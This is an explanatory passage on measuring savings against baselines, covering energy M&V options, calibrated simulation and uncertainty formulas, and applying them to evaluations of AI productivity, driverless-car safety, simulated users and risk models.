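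The full version of the ASHRAE formula corrects for autocorrelation by reducing the number of readings that count as independent. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is 0.3, a year of 365 daily readings counts as about 197 independent readings. If the correlation is 0.8, it counts as only 41. For a daily model with a CV(RMSE) of 20 percent and a saving of 10 percent, the uncertainty is about 30 percent of the saving at a correlation of 0.3 and 67 percent at 0.8. The advantage of daily data over monthly bills can therefore range from large to almost none, depending on the autocorrelation.

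*Accuracy of automated measurement and verification (M&V) techniques for energy savings* (Granderson, Touzani and colleagues, 2016) tested ten models that use 15-minute data, including several based on machine learning. The dataset covered 537 commercial buildings, 441 of which had enough data to fit each model to one year and predict the next. None of the buildings had known major efficiency work, so any savings calculated from those predictions should have been close to zero.

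The median CV(RMSE) for daily energy use, which measures prediction error relative to average use, was 13 percent when averaged over the ten models. A regression using only the time of the week and the outdoor temperature did about as well (12.7 percent) as a combination of machine-learning methods (11.7 percent). Most of the benefit seems to come from the finer data rather than from more complex algorithms. Shortening the baseline to six months raised the median error to only 15 percent, but shortening it to three months raised it to 20 percent.

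The errors over a whole year matter more for savings. With a typical model, a quarter of the buildings used at least 6 percent less energy than predicted, so a contractor who had done nothing in those buildings could have reported a saving of at least 6 percent. Most models predicted slightly too much energy use overall, which would exaggerate savings. The researchers could not tell whether the models were wrong or the buildings had become more efficient.

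Gondian and Thiery avoided that ambiguity by simulating 3,000 French homes over six years of real weather, with no renovations. They fitted each model to one year and predicted the other five, which gave 90,000 tests per method. A correct 95 percent interval should contain the true annual use in 95 percent of tests. Methods that ignored autocorrelation produced intervals that were too narrow. The ASHRAE formula did well on average, but its accuracy varied greatly with the autocorrelation. Two more elaborate methods, a Bayesian model and (for simpler regressions) the Newey-West correction, stayed close to 95 percent throughout.

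The methods did worse on real buildings. Gondian and Thiery cite a 2019 test by Touzani and colleagues in which the best method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 71 percent of the time. The simulated homes included changing weather and occupants who went to work or cooked, but not larger changes such as someone moving out or adding a server room. Gondian and Thiery suggest that such changes in the real buildings, rather than bad statistics, may explain the 2019 result. That would mean the methods were not at fault, but it would not help a building owner much, because real buildings do change and the stated uncertainty covers only the model's error.

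*AI-Powered Measurement & Verification*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, explains how to build a baseline from many small decision trees and calculate its uncertainty in line with ASHRAE's Guideline 14. But ASHRAE's formula comes from work on linear models, and Gondian and Thiery list uncertainty for models built from decision trees as an open problem. Such a baseline may therefore predict very well but have a misleading margin of error.

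### Sorting projects by how readable the result is

The fact sheet *Connecticut Advanced M&V Pilot* describes a pilot that used Option C with hourly data. Utilities proposed 34 commercial buildings where they expected savings of at least 5 percent. Analysts built a baseline model for each, and 28 met targets for fit like those in the California guidance. Work went ahead at 26 of them, mostly on lighting.

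The analysts plotted the running total of predicted minus actual use. A steady saving produces a fairly straight rising line, while a bend suggests that something else has changed. One grocery store's line bent in May and July. The analysts used these charts, the expected savings and the gap between the claimed and metered figures to sort the projects into four groups:

| Group | Projects | Claimed saving (kWh) | Metered saving (kWh) | Realization rate |
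|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady saving, within 20% of the claim | 6 | 3,236,100 | 2,728,540 | 84% |
| Steady saving, at least 35% from the claim | 5 | 2,799,540 | 1,537,768 | 55% |
| Irregular pattern | 9 | 3,626,699 | 188,963 | 5% |
| Expected saving under 5% after all | 6 | 652,515 | 1,503,350 | 230% |

Altogether the meters showed 57 percent of the claimed savings, which is similar to the realization rates in other programs. But the total combines results that vary widely in reliability. The 230 percent in the last group is unreliable because those owners had installed less than planned and the savings were too small to separate from noise. The nine projects in the third group may have saved more than the 5 percent measured, since new equipment or longer opening hours could have hidden their savings.

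The 84 percent also calls for caution, because the analysts put projects in the first group partly for matching the claim. Combining the two groups with steady savings avoids that problem and gives a realization rate of just over 70 percent. This is probably the most informative figure from the pilot, but it may be too favorable because it excludes projects with irregular patterns, which can also result from a badly installed measure.

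Few companies sort their AI projects this way. A firm with 26 departments using an AI assistant could plot each department's output against a forecast and set aside those that had reorganized or lost a big customer. It would then know how much of its average came from departments where the comparison was meaningful.

### An assistant introduced in stages

Companies can improve on a simple before-and-after comparison by introducing a tool to different people at different times. The people still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it, as the homes in the Illinois weatherization queue did.

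Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such a rollout to study an AI assistant for customer-support agents. The review *Empowering Business Transformation (2023)* reports that productivity rose among the 5,179 agents, customers became more positive and fewer agents quit. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little.

The baseline in a staggered rollout is each agent's own earlier work, adjusted for how the work of colleagues without the assistant changed over the same months. This removes the effects of fixed differences in skill and of any event that affected everyone, such as a rise in complaints after a faulty product update. The choice of who goes first can still bias the result. If managers start with teams that are already improving, the estimated effect of the assistant will include progress it didn't cause. Spillovers between colleagues can also distort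 the comparison, as they can in a trial.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would judge progress by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The company reached its goal, as pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

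How much of this was due to AI depends on the baseline. He and colleagues compared each developer's output after starting to use AI with the same person's output before, and used developers whose AI use had not changed in those months to correct for company-wide trends. They estimated the average effect of adoption in several ways:

| Method | Average increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Own past, with one correction for the period after the mandate | 42% |
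| Own past, compared with colleagues in the same month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted as controls, first method | 14% (weak evidence) |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted as controls, second method | 18% (not statistically significant) |

These averages combine the first weeks of use with later months, when the effect seemed larger. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. They argue that the strictest methods understate an effect that grows over time, because these methods treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a general trend. That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if something else had raised everyone's output that spring. By then AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests, which left few people working without it for comparison.

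He and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Better AI models could also have played a part, so the researchers looked for a jump in output after each major release. They found jumps, but they also found an equally large one after a fictitious release dated August 2025. They concluded that they could not use their data to separate the effect of a particular model from the general rise in use.

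The wider boundary also revealed drawbacks that counting pull requests misses. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent as automated review spread. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Because the company had many AI enthusiasts and set no usage limits, He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

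### From code written to software used

A company can double its pull requests without selling any more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, the estimated effect became smaller at each stage:

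| Weekly activity | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. When AI speeds up only the writing of code, these steps limit how much the developer can finish.

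As a baseline, they matched each AI user with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, since many supposed non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. Because people may try new tools when they are about to be busy, the matched developer had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. They also applied the method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects bursts of activity. But anything else that raised or lowered developers' output from one year to the next would still count as an effect of AI.

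The 180 percent figure is easy to misread for two reasons. First, it is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 counts for more than one who goes from 100 to 110. The average increase for these two is 55 percent, but their total rises by 11 percent. Second, the estimate for releases covers only people who had published one in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. The effect on commits was smaller for more active developers. If those who publish releases are more active than the rest, part of the drop from 180 to 30 percent comes from comparing different people.

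Evidence from four app marketplaces supports the general pattern. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or users need longer to find them.

### Young workers and the labor market

Labor economists use the widest boundary. They often rank occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it could do, and then compare employment trends in occupations with high and low exposure. Brookings describes this method in a review of the research.

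In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The figure measures employment in exposed jobs relative to its growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in the less exposed group and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed group, the gap would be 19 percent, but exposed employment would have fallen only 11 percent. People who change occupation can also widen the gap. If each group starts with 100 people and 5 young programmers move to less exposed jobs, the groups end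 up with 95 and 105 people, a gap of almost 10 percent even though everyone still has a job.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the study first appeared in August 2025. Interest rates had risen sharply around the time ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* corrected for shocks to individual firms and still found a gap of 16 percent, which remained when technology firms were excluded. These results make a slump at particular employers a weak explanation, but they don't rule out a change that affected junior staff in exposed occupations at many firms, such as moving their work abroad.

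A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also reports that employment among older workers in the same occupations was stable. This is consistent with the theory that AI replaces beginners, but also with a general hiring freeze, because when an employer stops recruiting, its youngest group of staff shrinks first, even if no one is dismissed.

According to SIEPR, other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year, so it could not have caused any decline that started earlier.

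The same change can look very different in figures for hiring and for total employment. Suppose an employer with 100 staff normally hires 10 people a year and cuts this to 8. Hiring falls by 20 percent, but headcount is only 2 percent lower after a year. The absence of widespread job losses therefore doesn't rule out an early but real decline in hiring.

### When finding no effect means there is none

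A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected an effect large enough to matter. With monthly data and a CV(RMSE) of 10 percent, a building project that seems to save 1 percent could be doing anything from saving 8 percent to increasing energy use by 6 percent. If the margin of error were 1 percentage point instead of 7, the owner could conclude that the project saves at most 2 percent.

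The same formula gives a rough idea of the smallest change a company could detect. The 26 minutes a day that users reported saving in the UK government's Copilot trial are about 5 percent of an eight-hour day. If a firm's monthly output varies by 10 percent around its forecast, a year of data before and after can reveal only changes of about 7 percent or more. A real saving of 26 minutes could easily be undetectable in the firm's results, even if staff spent all of it on extra work. Similarly, the 18 percent estimate for the software developers is close to the other estimates but less precise, so its lack of statistical significance is not evidence that AI did nothing.

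An average near zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Generative AI in Action (2026)*, an experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, response times fell by about 12 percent in the first of five groups of agents and rose by about 9 percent in the fifth. Combining only those two groups would have shown almost no change, although the tool affected both.

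Evaluators can detect smaller effects by combining many sites. If each of 100 buildings has an uncertainty of 7 percent of its energy use, and their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the average is 0.7 percent. But errors that all the buildings share do not cancel. In the 2016 test by Granderson and colleagues, a typical model predicted about 1 percent too much energy use for the median building, which would look like a saving, and adding more buildings would only have made that false saving look more certain. Similarly, with payroll records for millions of workers, there is little doubt that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind, but having so many records does not help to show whether AI is the reason.

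## Calibrated simulation where no baseline was recorded

Comparing a building's energy use before and after a project requires meter readings from before it, and a new building has none. Suppose a developer installs an efficient ventilation system in a new building. The saving depends on how much energy the building would have used with an ordinary system. Under Option D of the IPMVP, engineers estimate this by simulation. They make a computer model of the building as it stands, adjust the model until it matches the real meter readings, then replace the efficient system in the model with an ordinary one and run it again.

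AI researchers also lack some of the baselines they need. They cannot rerun a fatal crash with an automated driver or observe how a country's economy would have developed without AI. They also use models, but often have less measured data to calibrate them.

### From the real building to the missing one

EVO recommends Option D mainly when the other options are not feasible. Besides new buildings, examples include an extension whose savings the owner wants to know separately, and a campus where one meter served every building until after the project. Simulation also suits projects with many measures that affect one another, because metering each one separately would be impractical or too expensive.

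FEMP (2024), the US program that advises federal agencies on energy, sets out the steps for calibrated simulation in its measurement guidelines. Engineers survey the equipment, measure the power that selected circuits draw, log how loads vary and ask the operators how they run the building. They enter all this into software such as EnergyPlus, which calculates energy use from hourly weather data. The weather data must cover the same calendar days as the utility bills, because average weather would create differences unrelated to the building. The engineers then compare the results with the bills, correct the inputs and repeat until the fit is close enough.

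EVO normally asks for twelve consecutive months of bills from a period of stable operation. A new building can take several months to fill with occupants and reach stable operation, so its first verified saving may come well over a year after it opens.

To create the baseline, engineers remove the efficiency measures from the fitted model and keep the weather and occupancy the same. For a new building, they often assume by convention that the baseline equipment just meets the minimum efficiencies in the building code. If most local developers already exceed the code, part of the calculated saving would have happened anyway.

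Simulation can also divide a saving among several measures, but the division depends on the order in which engineers add them. Suppose a building uses 100 units of heating fuel. Insulation would cut its need for heat by 20 percent, and a new boiler would use 20 percent less fuel for the same heat. Together they would cut fuel use to 64 units, a saving of 36 rather than 40. If the engineers add the insulation first, it gets credit for 20 units and the boiler for 16. If they add the boiler first, the credits are reversed. FEMP recommends starting with measures that change the building's heating and cooling needs, but the resulting division is no more correct than the reverse.

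### How close the fit has to be

EVO refers engineers to ASHRAE and FEMP for numerical limits. FEMP's guidelines reproduce the limits from ASHRAE's Guideline 14:

| Data used for the fit | Mean bias error | CV(RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Within ±5% | At most 15% |
| Hourly | Within ±10% | At most 30% |

The mean bias error shows whether the model is too high or too low overall:

mean bias error = sum of (simulated − metered) ÷ sum of metered

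Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. If the meter reads 100 in each of two months and the model gives 120 and 80, the mean bias error is zero. The CV(RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging them, is 20 percent, so the model fails the monthly limit. The hourly limits are looser, but FEMP considers hourly calibration generally more accurate because it compares many more points.

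Even a detailed model is a forecast until it is fitted to measurements. According to LEEDuser, an online guide to green-building certification, design-stage models contain many assumptions about occupancy, temperature settings and weather, which calibration replaces with real data. Checking the Michigan audit software's estimates against monthly bills, with a 5 percent limit on the difference, would have exposed its overestimate of the homes' gas use.

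### Two formulas that always agree

EVO gives two ways to calculate the saving. Suppose the fitted model puts annual energy use at 1,000 MWh with the efficient system and 1,200 MWh without it, while the meter reads 1,040. The first formula uses only the model:

1,200 − 1,000 = 200 MWh

The second uses the meter reading and then corrects for the calibration error, the 40 MWh by which the model falls short of the meter:

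1,200 − 1,040 + 40 = 200 MWh

The two formulas would agree whatever the meter showed, because the correction is itself 1,040 − 1,000 and the meter reading cancels out. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that 200 is right. The reading affects the calculated saving only at the earlier step of fitting the model.

Both formulas assume that the model makes the same error with and without the efficient system. Whether it does depends on where the missing 40 MWh went:

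| Why the model is 40 MWh too low | Real use without the measure (MWh) | Real saving (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a server room that uses 40 either way | 1,240 | 200 |
| It underestimates all energy use by 4% | 1,248 | 208 |
| The efficient system works worse than assumed | 1,200 | 160 |
| Staff work later than assumed, which would cost 80 with an ordinary system | 1,280 | 240 |

In the third case, the formulas overstate the saving by a quarter. The model would still pass the monthly bias limit, because ASHRAE's limits apply to total energy use rather than to the saving, and 40 is less than 4 percent of 1,040.

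For existing buildings with a baseline model fitted to earlier bills, FEMP also lets engineers subtract the new meter reading directly from the updated baseline, which here would give savings of 160 MWh. This method doesn't assume equal errors, but the answer is right only if the baseline model has no error.

### A correct total with the wrong parts

A model can match every bill and still predict the wrong saving. Suppose a house loses 100 units of heat over a winter, 60 through the walls and 40 through drafts. A model that assumes 40 through the walls and 60 through drafts gives the same total. Both losses rise in colder weather, so the mistake may not show up in the monthly bills. But if new insulation halves the loss through the walls, it saves 30 units, while the model predicts 20.

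*A Method to Test Model Calibration Techniques* (Judkoff, Polly and Neymark, 2016) explains why this happens so easily. A building model has many uncertain inputs and perhaps a dozen monthly bills to fit them to, so many combinations of inputs match the bills. The paper treats a large disagreement between the model and the truth on any important measure as a sign of compensating errors.

Nobody knows the true value of every model input for a real house, so Judkoff and colleagues test calibration methods on invented houses. One person secretly chooses the inputs, simulates the house and generates its energy bills. A second person receives the bills, a plausible range for each uncertain input and the values an energy auditor would probably have recorded, then calibrates a model. They compare the fitted model with the hidden one by checking how well it matches the bills, how close its inputs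 are to the true values and how accurately it predicts the saving from a retrofit. They can also check whether calibration improved the prediction, because a better fit to the bills can come with a worse estimate of the saving.

RESNET (2016), a US standards body for home energy ratings, turned the test into a national standard. The test deliberately uses the same program to generate the bills and to fit them, so any mistake in the program's physics affects both steps equally and goes undetected. Judkoff and colleagues therefore still want data from real houses for the final check.

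### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used simulation to estimate how its software would have handled fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs and other evidence. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed the simulated car's approach so that it would hit the other party if neither reacted, and let it drive normally from there.

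They ran 91 such replacements in 72 crashes:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Replacing a driver who ran a red light with software that stops at red lights removes the crash almost by definition. A collection of human crashes also contains none that only an automated driver would cause. The 82 percent success rate in the bottom row is more informative because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which no driver could have done much about.

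The simplifications could bias the result in either direction. The other driver in the simulation never brakes or swerves, which makes a crash harder to avoid. But the police evidence left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the software's view, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level.

This design reverses Option D, in which an energy engineer meters the building with the measure installed and simulates it without the measure. Scanlon and colleagues had records of crashes without the automated driver and simulated the same situations with it. They fitted each reconstruction to evidence from the crash but could only predict the software's response, so their result is closer to an estimate that an engineer makes before installing the measure.

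The human drivers were also an easy standard to beat, since police reported that many of them were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a model of a sober human who is watching the danger. Researchers can fit this type of model to recorded crashes and near-crashes. In the 16 situations that required emergency braking or steering, the software prevented 12 crashes and the simulated human prevented 10. This difference is too small to establish much. However, the simulated human started each emergency at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison left out any benefit of more careful driving beforehand.

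Waymo's road data now allow a partial check of the replay. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, which is still too few to test fatal crashes alone. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. The reduction in injury crashes was 96 percent at intersections but only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, which fits the replay fairly well. These results support the general picture but cannot confirm the 82 percent, which applies to 39 drivers in one city and software from 2021.

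Waymo has also simulated crashes that its safety drivers may have prevented. For 2019, it counted 47 collisions or other contacts in 6.1 million miles, 29 of which occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that such simulations cannot establish exactly what would have happened. A pedestrian might have jumped back, or a driver who braked in time might have reacted too late. The paper suggests assigning probabilities to several possible reactions, which would at least show the uncertainty.

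### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Replays cover only crashes that have already happened. To estimate how often an automated driver would crash in ordinary traffic, researchers need a simulated city in which other drivers make mistakes about as often as real drivers do.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a driving test that its developers calibrate to real crash statistics. They estimate how much each kind of human error contributes to each type of crash, then adjust how often the errors occur until the simulated mix of crashes is close to the real one. Doubling an error's frequency does not exactly double the crashes it causes, so they adjust in small steps and rerun the simulation after each one.

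The simulation is calibrated, but to the mix of crashes among human drivers. If there are more kinds of error than types of crash, several sets of error rates could produce the same mix, just as heat loss through walls or drafts can produce the same heating bill. The test also has to assume that people behave around an automated car as they do around each other. If they follow it more closely because it brakes gently, or cut in because they expect it to yield, the simulation could match today's crash statistics and still give the wrong crash rate for the automated car.

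*TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate for Autoware Universe, a free automated driving system. In about 6,000 simulated runs, cars driven by its planning software crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles, which is about 2,000 times the average human rate. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so poor sensors cannot be the reason. The planner may be very bad, the simulated traffic may be unrealistically hostile, or both. *TeraSim* presents the result as validation that the simulator can estimate crash rates, but validating it would require a comparison with Autoware's record on real roads. Without that comparison, the figure is more useful for finding faults in the planner than for predicting its safety.

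### Simulated users

Developers of AI agents often test them on simulated customers. For example, one language model plays a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, and the agent has to handle the request. Thousands of these conversations cost little, and developers can repeat them whenever they change the agent. Unlike builders of crash models, they can also compare their simulated customers with real people.

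*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. The agent was the same throughout, so differences in the results came from the users. The simulated users behaved more alike and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously than people did.

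*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer altered the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Those errors could cancel out in an average, so a simulator might predict the overall success rate correctly but mislead a developer about which tasks need work. The simulated users were also the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

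A developer may only want to know which of two agents is better. A simulator that inflates scores does no harm then, provided it inflates both agents' scores equally. If agent A scores 70 percent and agent B 65, and each would score 10 points lower with real people, A is still ahead. But A might do well only when customers volunteer every detail, and with real customers it might fall to 50 while B falls to 55. The comparison therefore depends on the simulator's errors being equal for both agents, just as energy engineers assume equal errors when they simulate a building with and without an energy-saving measure. A developer can test this assumption by giving both agents to a small sample of real users.

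### From task savings to national productivity

Economic models scale up AI's effect on individual tasks to a whole country. The simplest ones multiply each task's share of total wages by the percentage AI saves on that task. If AI cuts costs by 25 percent on tasks that account for 20 percent of wages, the total gain is 5 percent, or about half a percentage point a year over ten years.

Anthropic's forecast of extra US productivity growth uses this approach, with time savings estimated by Claude. Anthropic checked those estimates against tracked software tasks, much like testing one component of a building, but did not fit the whole calculation to measured national output. The forecast also covers ten years and assumes that everyone adopts the technology, so nobody can yet compare it with the result.

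An economist could first test a model of this kind against the present by putting in today's rate of adoption, calculating the gain that should already have appeared, and looking for it in the data. The gain would be hard to detect, because national productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from year to year for other reasons. Survey estimates of the time saved across the workforce would be easier to compare with the model's prediction, but they rely on people's own guesses.

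Even if a model's result matches the measured gain closely, its assumptions could contain errors that cancel out. Suppose the measured gain is 2 percent. One model reaches it by assuming that 20 percent of work involves AI and that this work becomes 10 percent more productive. Another assumes 40 percent of work and a gain of 5 percent. If use then spreads to 60 percent of work, the first model predicts a total gain of 6 percent and the second predicts 3 percent. Measuring use and the gain per task separately would show which model is closer.

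A model that matches both could still give an inaccurate national total if it covers only individual tasks, because it would leave out limits that arise in later steps. On GitHub, for example, the human work of reviewing and releasing software limited the gains from faster coding.

### Calibrating a model of a harm that has never occurred

Risk models that use the results of misuse trials usually need at least three quantities: how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a success would cause. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, access to AI raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and each success causes 500 million dollars of damage. The added harm is

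20 × 0.02 × 500 million = 200 million dollars a year

A trial can help estimate the increase from 1 to 3 percent, at least for the tasks and people it includes, but not the 20 groups or the 500 million dollars. If only 2 groups a year make an attempt, the added harm is 20 million dollars, and improving the trial would not reveal the tenfold error. A modeler could compare predicted losses with recorded ones for common crimes such as online fraud, but there is no such record for an engineered pandemic.

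Energy engineers have a milder version of this problem when they model a building before it opens. FEMP tells them to compare the result with other buildings of similar operation and function. A risk modeler can likewise use natural epidemics, laboratory accidents or conventional attacks to estimate the damage. The matches are imperfect because someone who deliberately causes an epidemic may choose a pathogen and a place that make it worse than a natural one.

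FEMP also allows calibration of separate systems within a building, and researchers can test the steps of an attack separately in safe conditions. But errors multiply across the steps. If a model overestimates the chance of passing each of five steps by 20 percent, it overestimates the chance of completing all five by a factor of about 2.5. The steps may also depend on each other, since a person skilled enough to pass the first is more likely to pass the second. Multiplying average success rates from separate trials would then underestimate how many people complete all five.

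Less severe events of the same kind can test the model as a whole. For Waymo's driver model, the test can use near-crashes, which are far more common than deaths. The builders of a cyberattack model could use it to predict next year's minor intrusions and publish the prediction in advance. An accurate prediction would justify more trust in the model's account of how attacks begin than in its estimate of the worst attacks, which may require different skills and motives.

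A period without attacks is evidence about how often they occur, but it rules out little. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, n years without one exclude only rates above about 3 ÷ n per year, with 95 percent confidence. Three years without an attack are therefore compatible with an average of up to one a year. Excluding a rate of one per century would take 300 years without an attack, and AI systems and attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

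## Choosing between isolation, whole-facility measurement and simulation

An engineer choosing between the protocol's options should first ask what the reader of the results needs to know. EVO suggests whole-facility measurement for readers who want to control a site's total energy costs, and isolation for those who want to know whether a particular energy-saving measure works. The contractor who installed a chiller and the building's owner can therefore reasonably want different measurements of the same project.

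The engineer then has to consider the project itself. EVO's main suggestions are:

| Situation | Isolation (A or B) | Whole facility (C) | Simulation (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader wants the saving from each measure | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reader wants only the site's total | No | Yes | Yes |
| The saving is under 10% of metered use (5% with daily or hourly data) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large effects cross the boundary | No | Yes | Yes |
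| No baseline data exist | No | No | Yes |
| Many unrelated changes are likely | Option A | No | Yes |
| Little money is at stake | Usually Option A | Only if the saving is large enough to detect | Rarely |

Other guides set different thresholds for a detectable saving. The U.S. Department of Energy says whole-building measurement generally needs savings of more than 10 to 15 percent. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Measurement & Verification (M&V) Protocol Selection Guide and Example M&V Plan* (2024), from a federal power supplier in the US Northwest, warns that results are often too uncertain when savings are below 3 to 5 percent. It tells engineers to change method if the expected margin of error is more than half the saving. The smallest acceptable saving under this rule varies by building, but it also depends on the confidence level used. One of Bonneville's examples uses 68 percent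 confidence, and a margin of error equal to 50 percent of the saving at that level would be more than 80 percent of the saving at 90 percent confidence.

Under Option A, the parties fix some of the figures in advance, which suits sites that are likely to change. If they agree on a chiller's cooling load and the owner later extends the building, the reported saving stays the same. This avoids a dispute about the extension, but the saving is then based on the agreed load rather than the real one.

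Missing records don't always make simulation necessary. When someone asked how to measure savings on a chiller without 12 months of bills, EVO recommended isolating the equipment and collecting baseline data before the work on it began. A company that hasn't yet introduced an AI assistant can likewise time its staff's work for a few weeks first.

EVO's guideline is that measurement should cost less than 10 percent of the annual saving. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) puts typical spending on measurement in its main federal contract program at 1.5 to 3 percent of guaranteed savings. It also suggests considering how much of the saving is in doubt. In its example, a $50,000 lighting project with 10 percent uncertainty has $5,000 at risk, while a $500,000 custom project with 20 percent uncertainty has $100,000 at risk, twenty times as much. Agencies have not always matched their measurement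 effort to the amount at risk. Schiller Associates (2000) found that measurement in federal contracts cost 2 to 14 percent of annual savings, and that this share was unrelated to project size.

### The boundary and the source of the comparison

These criteria mostly help an engineer decide where to measure, not how to estimate what would have happened without the energy-saving measure. Options A, B and C set the measurement boundary, and each can be combined with several sources for the counterfactual. For example, EVO allows on/off tests with either isolation or whole-facility measurement. Option D is a partial exception because it specifies a model as the source, but the model can cover either one system or a whole site.

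Earlier examples show how the two choices combine:

| Source of the counterfactual | One task or system | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance | Google's data-center cooling under direct AI control | Commercial buildings in the Connecticut pilot |
| Switching on and off | Cooling plants run by AI on alternate days | A whole building metered with its new controls on, then off |
| Random assignment | METR's trial of programming tasks | The Michigan weatherization experiment |
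| Model | Nantum AI's controls in San Francisco | A new building under Option D |

METR timed individual tasks and the Michigan economists used households' entire energy bills, but both relied on random assignment. A company could similarly randomize single emails or whole branches. Readers therefore can't infer from randomization that a study counted side effects, or from company-wide coverage that AI caused the change. A report on an AI system should state both its measurement boundary and how it made the comparison.

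Adding up isolated measurements doesn't produce a whole-facility measurement. An energy services firm asked EVO whether it was measuring the whole facility when it added up submeter readings from all the equipment it had replaced, such as three of a shop's five rooftop units. EVO replied that this was still isolation. Similarly, a company that adds up the minutes AI saves on every email has measured AI's effect only on email.

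### One support desk, three answers

Suppose a company gives all 200 of its customer-support agents an AI assistant, mainly to draft email replies. Together the agents work 8,000 hours a week and answer 16,000 emails about new problems. They spend the rest of their time on phone calls, follow-up emails and meetings.

To isolate the task, the company takes 8,000 emails, randomly decides which ones agents may answer with the assistant, and times the replies. They take an average of 15 minutes without it and 12 minutes with it. Over a week's emails, the saving is

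16,000 × 3 minutes = 800 hours

If reply times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the margin of error is about 100 hours at 90 percent confidence.

To measure the whole desk, the company uses weekly records from the year before it introduced the assistant. It fits a model that predicts hours worked from the number and type of problems solved, counting a customer who writes twice about the same problem only once. In the following year, the desk solves problems that would previously have taken 8,400 hours a week, so the saving is

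8,400 − 8,000 = 400 hours

With a typical weekly error of 10 percent, ASHRAE's formula gives a margin of about 250 hours at the same confidence level, assuming errors in different weeks are unrelated. That is more than half the saving, so under Bonneville's rule the company should look for another method. At 68 percent confidence, the margin would be about 150 hours and the result would pass.

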